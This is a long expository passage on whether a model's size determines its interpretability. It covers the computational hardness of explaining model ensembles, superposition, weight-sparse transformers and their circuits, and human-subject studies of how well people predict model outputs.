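An ensemble of just two linear models can be computationally hard to explain, even though each member is about as simple as a model can be. The proof uses Subset-Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. Suppose five yes/no inputs have weights 3, 7, 12, 19 and 30. One model approves when the total weight of the yes inputs is at least 34, the other approves when it is at most 34, and the ensemble approves only when both do. The total must then be exactly 34, and only one of the 32 possible combinations of inputs produces it (3 + 12 + 19). For a long list of large numbers, nobody knows a polynomial-time way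 to tell whether the ensemble approves any combination at all.

A few trees are much easier to explain than a few linear models. If we choose one leaf from each tree, the paths to those leaves either contradict each other or describe a block of inputs on which every tree's vote is fixed. A computer can check every combination of leaves to find, for instance, the fewest facts about the applicant that would have to change to reverse the decision. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a billion combinations, which is manageable. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have fewer leaves in total (800 rather than 3,000) but about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

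If size means the total number of leaves, the smaller ensemble can be far harder to explain, at least by this method. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want computable explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This is nearly the opposite of what someone would choose for simulatability, which favours small trees. The advice has limits because the running time is exponential in the number of trees. Ten trees with 1,000 leaves each give up to 10³⁰ combinations.

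Contrary to the common belief, a low parameter count does not guarantee computational interpretability. A pair of linear models with 100 inputs has 202 parameters, fewer than half as many as ARC's unexplained network, yet it belongs to a class that is hard to explain. A large number of leaves does not rule out computational interpretability either, because a single tree with a million leaves belongs to a class for which four of the five queries are easy. Size still matters within each class, since a bigger tree takes longer to process, but the type of model and the way its parts combine determine how quickly that time grows with size.

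### Does this apply to real models?

The five-input ensemble is easy to explain in practice because a person or computer can check all 32 combinations of its inputs. The same is true in principle of any single model with a finite number of input combinations, because someone could work out every answer once and store it. Hardness in this sense is a property of an infinite family of models, not of any single model in it. The proofs therefore show that a low parameter count doesn't guarantee that models stay easy to explain as the number of inputs grows. They can't show that a particular small model is opaque, whereas ARC's network was evidence of that.

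The hard pairs of linear models also need weights with many digits. If every weight is a whole number between 0 and 100, two linear models with 100 inputs can produce about 100 million pairs of totals, which a computer can tally. For the pair to be hard in the way the proof requires, each weight might need 100 or more binary digits. The pair would then take around 20,000 bits to write down, about three times as many as 202 ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it is simple by parameter count but less so by description length. However, Bassan and colleagues showed that counting and Shapley values stay hard even with small weights if the number of linear models is unlimited.

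Another objection is that worst cases may be rare. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for an analysis that better reflects how difficult models are to interpret in practice. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) identifies quantities, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules in the model, that make some hard queries efficient when they are small. People also solve large cases of NP-complete problems with enough effort. Eurasia Review describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the best route in March 2003, but the proof that no shorter one existed was not finished until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. Similarly, someone can often find a small change that would reverse a model's decision long before anyone can prove that no smaller change would do.

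Worst-case hardness for a class of models doesn't mean that every model in the class is hard to explain. This objection has less force for someone who needs a guarantee for any model they might be given, since they can't assume it will be an easy one.

Questions about readable models can also be computationally hard to answer. Suppose the lender adds ½ × (owns a car) to the loan rule. The other three terms always give a whole number, so an extra half can never lift a total from below 3 to 3. Car ownership therefore never affects a decision, even though its weight isn't zero. Checking this for a long sum requires finding out whether any combination of the other terms falls just short of the threshold, a problem much like Subset-Sum. Generalized additive models are sums of curves that a reader can plot one at a time. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved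 that checking whether an input is irrelevant to these models is coNP-complete when the inputs take discrete values, such as yes and no. The check is easy with continuous inputs and smooth curves, because an input is then irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere.

For most other queries they found the opposite pattern. If each input has only a few possible values, finding the minimum change or the smallest sufficient reason is easy for any additive model, even one whose curves are neural networks. With continuous inputs, these queries are still easy for smooth curves but hard for neural ones. To make explanations feasible, they suggest grouping inputs into bands or rounding the weights. Doing either to a finished model changes it slightly, so the explanations describe the changed model rather than the original.

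### Answers without understanding

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other facts, however unlikely, so it may have to include nearly all the facts. Researchers have responded by allowing reasons that hold with a stated probability. "No income" leads to refusal in three cases out of four, so it counts as a reason at the 75 percent level. But this looser definition can make reasons harder to find. Adding "has savings" lowers the chance of refusal from 75 to 50 percent, so a computer can't rely on dropping facts one at a time. Finding a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary facts is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) recount in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

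They proved that a similar question about the whole model can be easier to answer than one about a single prediction. If two random applicants both have an income or both lack one, the chance that they get the same decision is about 81 percent. If they also match on savings, it rises to 87.5 percent. Averaged over all applicants, matching on another fact never lowers this chance, so dropping facts one at a time does work. When the average is measured over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time even for a neural network, while the corresponding question about a single prediction remains NP-hard.

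Barceló and colleagues don't claim that these results measure human understanding. They present them as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and folk beliefs about a subjective one. A computer can find the minimum change for a tree with a million leaves almost instantly, but the person who receives the answer learns about one applicant and very little about the tree. Anyone who reads the pair of linear models can see the whole mechanism, which is that they approve only an exact total, but with enough inputs and long enough weights, that reader may still be unable to name a single approved input.

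A correct explanation can still be useless to a person. In ten-bit parity, every bit affects every output, so the smallest sufficient reason is always all ten bits. A computer can establish this quickly from the decision tree with 1,024 leaves, but someone who received that explanation for many inputs might never realise that the model checks whether the number of ones is odd.

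## Large models whose workings can be explained

Researchers have made some neural networks easier to understand by giving them more neurons, which suggests that size alone doesn't make a network opaque. One explanation is that when a network has too few neurons for everything it represents, unrelated concepts have to share them, which can make the network hard to understand. ARC's handcrafted network fits this explanation, since it was larger and clearer than the trained one.

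### Many concepts in few neurons

In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A network would be easiest to interpret if it had one neuron for each feature. But most neurons in real language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to overlap.

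*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why sharing a number between features can help. Suppose a network has only one number to record two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can store the first minus the second, and a later step can read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature independently occurs in 1 percent of inputs, both occur in one input in 10,000. A network that reserved the number for the first feature would miss the second in one input in 100. Sharing is therefore more accurate when features are rare, but anyone who inspects the number will find that it has two unrelated meanings.

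Two numbers can hold three features in a similar way. Each feature gets a direction in a plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. When only one feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers that feature exactly. But if all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from having no features present.

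More neurons reduce the overlap that a network can't avoid. If each of d features has a direction of length 1 in a space of m dimensions, one per neuron, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least

d(d − m)/m,

counting each pair twice. For 100 features the minimum is 100 with 50 neurons, 25 with 80 neurons, and zero with 100. A wider network with the same features could therefore give each neuron a clearer meaning.

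Extra room in a network might not make it easier to interpret, however. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when no features overlap, if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. A larger network may also represent more features, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that superposition gets worse in larger models for this reason. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), networks trained to resist misleading inputs represented more features when the task was simple relative to their capacity, and fewer when it was complex. So if the superposition hypothesis is right, extra room should help if something stops the network from filling it with more features. The superposition hypothesis also has more support in small artificial networks, whose features researchers choose, than in large language models. Barez, Wu and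 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list it among the field's core hypotheses.

### The same connections, spread over more neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the effect of adding neurons without adding nonzero parameters. Their network took 32 yes/no inputs in eight groups of four, and was supposed to output yes if all the inputs in at least one group were yes. With eight hidden neurons, it was correct 78.7 percent of the time, and its weights showed a clear pattern for only some of the groups.

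They then replaced each neuron with two, each keeping the connections to half of the inputs. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero parameters the same, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4 percent when they kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7 percent when they divided the inputs at random.

Random division helps because it separates most pairs of groups. Two groups interfere fully in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs feed into it. When each neuron keeps a random half of the inputs, the chance of this is about 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was. Random division also splits up the inputs within a group, which is presumably why it worked less well than keeping each group's inputs together.

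The wider networks' weights were also less entangled by several measures. But Kong and colleagues didn't test whether people understood these networks better, and the networks were tiny.

### A transformer made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table of weights to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. They also kept about three quarters of the neurons inactive at any moment.

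The models learned to predict Python code. To study them, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, the right choice depends on whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Each node in a circuit was a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and each edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search removed nodes by mean-ablation, which freezes a node at its average value over the training data so that it no longer carries information about the particular input. The search kept as few nodes as it could while still reaching a set level of performance, roughly equivalent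 to giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent.

The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models (ones with few or no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they froze only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the task collapsed, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

They then varied the total number of parameters and the number of nonzero parameters separately. Reducing the number of nonzero parameters while keeping the total fixed made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without changing the number of nonzero parameters made the circuits smaller and improved the predictions. If circuit size is a fair measure of mechanistic interpretability, this is direct evidence that raising a model's parameter count can make it more interpretable.

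Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three circuits because the circuits looked simple.

#### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on self-attention, in which each token has a key and a value, and the token at the current position has a query. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the model copies to the current position.

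Suppose the code so far is print('hello. The model treats the opening bracket and quotation mark together as one token. The circuit works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. The other shows the type, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the detector as the key and the type as the value. The query is always the same positive number, so the current position attends to the opening mark.
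3. The model copies the type to the current position. Here it is negative, which makes the single closing mark more likely. A positive number would favour the double one.

A person can follow this circuit in a minute, although nobody could work through the whole model by hand. But the circuit is connected to the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

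A second circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

#### Counting brackets

The bracket circuit determines whether the model closes a list with ] or ]]. It first detects each opening bracket. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the text so far, giving every token about the same weight, and the model uses this average to measure how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares the average with a threshold and favours ]] if the average is higher.

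Anyone who knows this can see how to fool the model, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 0.075:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ], correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]], correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ], wrong |
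| Flat list after a comment with a stray [ | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]], wrong |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. The complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may also rely on an average, though a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

An account of the model's parts predicted errors on inputs that the 20 tasks didn't include, which is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is. Here, mechanistic interpretability led to some functional interpretability. But the account is incomplete. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers simplified the description by merging parts that seemed redundant and omitting others.

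### Cost, and circuits that mislead

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, because modern chips are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers and scattered zeros waste most of that speed. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect models trained this way to match the most capable ones, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

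The pruning can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to predict "is" after a phrase with a man's name, like "when Leo went home," and "when" after one with a woman's name. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she," took about 10 nodes. Since the method can find a small circuit for a nonsensical task, the circuit it finds for a real task may not match how the model does that task.

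Drori found this kind of mismatch in real tasks. In one, the model had to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person named. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. Many of the pruned circuits seem to have done this, because they were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in those cases, so it can't have been using this shortcut. Some nodes also had different meanings in the full and pruned models.

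These results count more against the 16-fold figure, which comes from automatic pruning, than against the bracket circuit, whose predictions held in the full model. Drori also froze nodes at zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average. Using zero gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but they produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple task of choosing between "he" and "she". Drori blames the pruning and thinks sparse training may still be worthwhile. A commenter suggested keeping the circuit and removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes, because removing all of them at once lets errors cancel out.

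### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then described those places with short Python tests, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

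A good description has to say both where the weight matters and where it doesn't. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore switched the weight back on only where the test was true, and required this to undo at least 75 percent of the damage. Switching it on only where the test was false could undo at most 25 percent. The test also couldn't be true in more than half of all places. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights in each model that passed:

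| Model | On the text used to write the test | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's in the first column and more than six times in the last, because most of the dense model's apparent successes failed on new text.

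One neuron in the code model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method gave each its own description, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have clear roles that the tests couldn't capture, because most tests covered only one word or its immediate neighbours. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if one includes the zeros. This is true but not very informative, because in a model that is 99 percent zeros, 99 percent of the parameters would count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero weights had been explained.

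### Does size help by itself?

The wider models at OpenAI were also sparse, so either width or sparsity could have made them clearer. To separate the two, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and varied the number of neurons in each layer. In some models, only the eight most active neurons in a layer could pass on a signal for each token. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then described each of 100 random neurons based on the text that activated it most, and used only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. Random guessing would score 0.5.

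| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, as accurate as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Wide dense | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making a dense model 32 times as wide raised the score by about 0.1, and limiting the number of active neurons raised it by another 0.2. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that predicts text equally well. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

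These models limit how many neurons are active, while OpenAI's limit how many weights are nonzero. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing weights is a straightforward way to ensure that the parts have few interactions, but he calls the cost of training "terrible". Limiting active neurons is cheaper and still allowed small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95 percent of the model's probability for "eat". At most 50 neurons were enough in 14 of 15 other examples.

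*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) started from the idea that larger image classifiers might rely less on superposition. In a large experiment where people judged single units, neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units more interpretable. This fits with Cedro and Chlebus's more recent finding that larger classifiers didn't consistently get better explanations.

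Size may help more when training rewards interpretability directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built by Guide Labs. Just before the output, a layer represents about 33,000 named concepts, along with other, unnamed information. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so a user can see which concepts favoured a word and turn them up or down. Across models trained with a thousandfold range of computing power, larger ones recognised the concepts more accurately and based more of each prediction on them. The interpretable design reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much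 computing power.

Guide Labs chose these measures and was testing its own product. The exact sum also covers only the last step. It can show that the concept "legal contract" raised the probability of a word, but an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters computes whether that concept is present. Madsen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a large model can be partly decomposable, but much weaker evidence that anyone understands how the rest of it works.

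### Explaining models that already exist

Companies won't retrain their best models with mostly zero weights at a hundred times the cost, so researchers also look for readable structure in dense models after training. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. The directions are learned so that a few at a time can reproduce the activity, and researchers hope each will match one feature. Sparse autoencoders apply the superposition hypothesis, so the readable version of the layer has many more parts than the original, and its dictionary can have millions of entries.

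Anthropic later extended this approach from single layers to whole computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the small neural networks inside an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, which imitates their computations using only a few features at a time. They could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an output, and draw the result as a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Researchers can therefore explain some outputs of commercial models in terms of the models' internal parts, which was impossible when Lillicrap and Kording wrote about image classifiers in 2019.

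But each graph covers one prompt, and it describes the replacement model rather than the original. Gao and colleagues note that the method doesn't fully explain why attention goes where it does. Whether the dictionaries find real features is also in doubt. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

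Korznikov and colleagues could check the features directly, because they knew which neurons their sparse model used. The directions that a transcoder found had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, while those that a sparse autoencoder found averaged 0.47. Transcoders therefore seem to be the better tool, but they recovered the true directions only roughly, even though the model was small and unusually easy to read.

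Learned dictionaries of features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of a model's ordinary neurons performed as well as circuits of the same size made of sparse autoencoder features. This counts against the view that dense models' neurons are too tangled to interpret, though a small circuit can still contain neurons with several meanings.

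Researchers still use dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include early work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In May, Anthropic reported preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. However, Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

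Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. In the sparse model, they found the number that represents the type of quotation mark. When they changed it to represent a single mark instead of a double one and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. These are early results, since both tasks were simple and the dense model had only four layers.

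### Is a large sparse model really a simple one?

One could object that a sparse model isn't really large. Extra zero weights made the loan rule larger but no harder to understand, and a transformer in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero might just be a small model padded with zeros.

The comparison at OpenAI answers part of this objection. The wider models had the same number of nonzero parameters as the narrower ones, so a difference in that number can't explain why their circuits were smaller. The wider models also had more neurons and different connections between them, so they weren't just the narrower models with zeros added, which would have made the same predictions as the originals.

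The wider models are also more complex by description length. Gao and colleagues note that the positions of the nonzero weights take more bits to specify as the total number of parameters grows. For example, if the positions follow no pattern that would shorten the list, listing them for a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million parameters and about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion. The weights' values take the same number of bits in both cases.

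The objection is more convincing if simplicity means having few connections per neuron, or a small circuit for each task. The wider models are simpler in both ways. But Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuits, so the link between small circuits and interpretability is partly true by definition, as it was when Billa and colleagues counted coefficients. The circuits worked out by hand are separate evidence, but there are only three. Korznikov and colleagues' model is a useful check because it doesn't depend on zero weights, and they scored each neuron by how well a description predicted its activity. It is simpler than the dense models only in that few of its neurons are active at a time.

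The objection also has some force because nobody yet understands any of these networks as a whole. Gao and colleagues can explain how their model uses 12 nodes to close a quotation mark, but nobody has explained everything the model does. These networks show only that people can understand some parts and behaviours of a complex model in detail.

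## Experiments on whether people understand simpler models better

In 2000 the machine learning researcher Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several groups have since tested this, and their results depend on what they asked people to do. Some asked people for their opinions, while others tested whether people could work out a model's output by hand, notice its mistakes, or predict its behaviour without seeing how it works.

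### Opinions about rules and trees

In an early survey, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people how understandable they found various models. Respondents judged decision trees more understandable than rule-based models. They also judged complex models less understandable than simple ones for at least one of the two datasets.

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about if-then rules that software had learned from data in four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people preferred longer ones.

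These judgments concerned plausibility, or how likely people are to accept a rule as an explanation for a prediction. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they measure by how accurately people apply a model to new cases. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but hardly anyone would accept it. The researchers relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that covers it. An extra condition can therefore make a rule more convincing without making it easier to use, so opinions like these are weak evidence about understanding.

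### Working out the output by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability directly. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person saw three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The models had two to five inputs, with names like "a" and "b" so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

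Participants first worked out whether a model would output yes or no for a given input. They saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum. Then one number in the input changed slightly, and participants had to give the new output without a fresh worksheet. A random guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
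|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

This matches the usual ranking of model types, but people did rather badly even on the readable models. Only about 27 percent of people worked out the logistic regression, if everyone else guessed. On the original input, the logistic regression was not significantly easier than the network, perhaps because the worksheets were so similar. People did worse on the network once the input changed, when their answers were no better than guesses.

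To study size, Slack and colleagues counted the operations needed to run each model on each input. In one of their trees, an input that reaches a leaf after five checks needs 17 operations, and one that takes ten checks needs 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations for trees, but not for logistic regressions or networks. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. However, every network was larger than every logistic regression, so the study doesn't show whether people struggled with the networks because of their size or their type.

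The result for trees is cleaner because all the models compared were trees, but it concerns the number of steps for one input, not the size of the whole tree.

More steps don't always lead to more mistakes. Slack and colleagues describe six studies by Isaac Lage and others, in which a total of 900 people used models made of if-then rules. Participants had to work out a model's answer, check a proposed answer, or say how a change would affect the answer. More complex rules slowed them down but didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Perhaps people with enough time can make up for some extra complexity by working more slowly.

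### Guessing, trusting and correcting a price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, that separately varied a model's size and whether participants could see inside it. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

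Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the model was presented, not from how good its predictions were.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. That model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, a rule most people can remember. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen these weights gave estimates for a new apartment that were close to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction,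 probably because they had learned the rule.

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw all eight weights of a linear model made the worst guesses about its predictions, worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result held in both experiments where they checked. A linear model with eight inputs is small, yet it was already too much for people to work through in their heads.

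People who saw the simple, visible model were better at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. People would have done better on these apartments to adopt the model's predictions than to adjust them. The first experiment was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

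The third experiment measured reliance in another way, as the share of the distance that people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes their guess to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between the two groups.

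The most surprising results were about how people handled the model's mistakes. The model gives bathrooms a large weight, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment, an explanation that fits this pattern well.

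The visible weights caused this harm. The number of inputs had so little effect on error detection that the fourth experiment used only the two-input model. But the weights were useful to the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Visible weights can therefore help someone looking for faults in a model but hinder someone judging a single case.

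All four experiments used the same kind of model and the same task, and all the participants were members of the public. The eight-input model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, as the formula for rent did, and this may have made people distrust the model for reasons unrelated to its size.

### Readable models and black boxes in public policy

Members of the public may be the wrong people to test, since many models are built for professionals to use. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school model predicted which students would fail their final year, so that the school could offer them tutoring. The property model predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

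Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the forest with explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values. Everyone also learned which inputs mattered most to the model overall. They then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name its most important input.

There was no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. People predicted the forest's outputs best, without SHAP in the school survey and with SHAP in the property survey. They also rated the readable models as more confusing. When asked for a tree's most important input, many people chose the one at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was right.

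Accuracy also did not clearly trade off against understanding. The best black box and the best readable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy in both domains. Bell and colleagues also compared the models on only the quarter of cases that each ranked highest, which matters if a school can tutor only a quarter of its students. On that measure, the best black box led by seven points for houses, and the two were level for students.

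These surveys are good evidence that a black box need not be harder to predict, but they don't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict. With about 160 answers per group, they could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Each person predicted only one output per model, and someone who knows schools might guess, without understanding the model, that a student with many absences will fail. Bell and colleagues also concede that the question about the most important input confused people, because it showed one student or house but asked about the model as a whole.

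### Available, compact and aligned

If people can predict a random forest, something other than its size must make it predictable. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of what that is. It separates computational simplicity, which is how little work a computer has to do, from cognitive simplicity, which is how easily a person can grasp the resulting behaviour. For example, a person can predict whether a language model will label a post political, even though the model uses billions of parameters to classify it.

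According to the theory, people can accurately predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it meets three conditions. Each condition corresponds to a step in forming a mental model, a person's internal picture of how something behaves.

- To recognise what the algorithm responds to, a person needs its concept to be *available*, meaning that it comes to mind easily. The number of likes on a post is available, but the number of bananas its author ate that day isn't.
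- To hold the behaviour in mind, a person needs it to be *compact*, meaning that it forms a single idea. This depends on the person, since expert chess players see one familiar pattern where novices see many separate pieces. An algorithm that picks out ten unrelated dog breeds isn't compact for anyone.
- To apply the idea correctly, a person needs the algorithm to be *aligned*, meaning that it uses the concept as the person would. A program that is supposed to tell cats from dogs, but often gets them wrong, isn't aligned.

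(This is a different sense of the word from "AI alignment".)

Popowski and colleagues tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant was assigned one algorithm without being told what it did. They spent at least a minute studying a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked ones at the bottom. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher. They practiced on ten pairs with feedback, then answered 30 without it, and earned a bonus for each correct answer above 15.

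On average, people were right 85 percent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 percent of the time for the other 20. The two groups didn't overlap, since the lowest score in the first was 79.6 percent and the highest in the second was 61.6 percent. No single condition, and no pair of them, had a significant effect without the rest. These are some of the algorithms:

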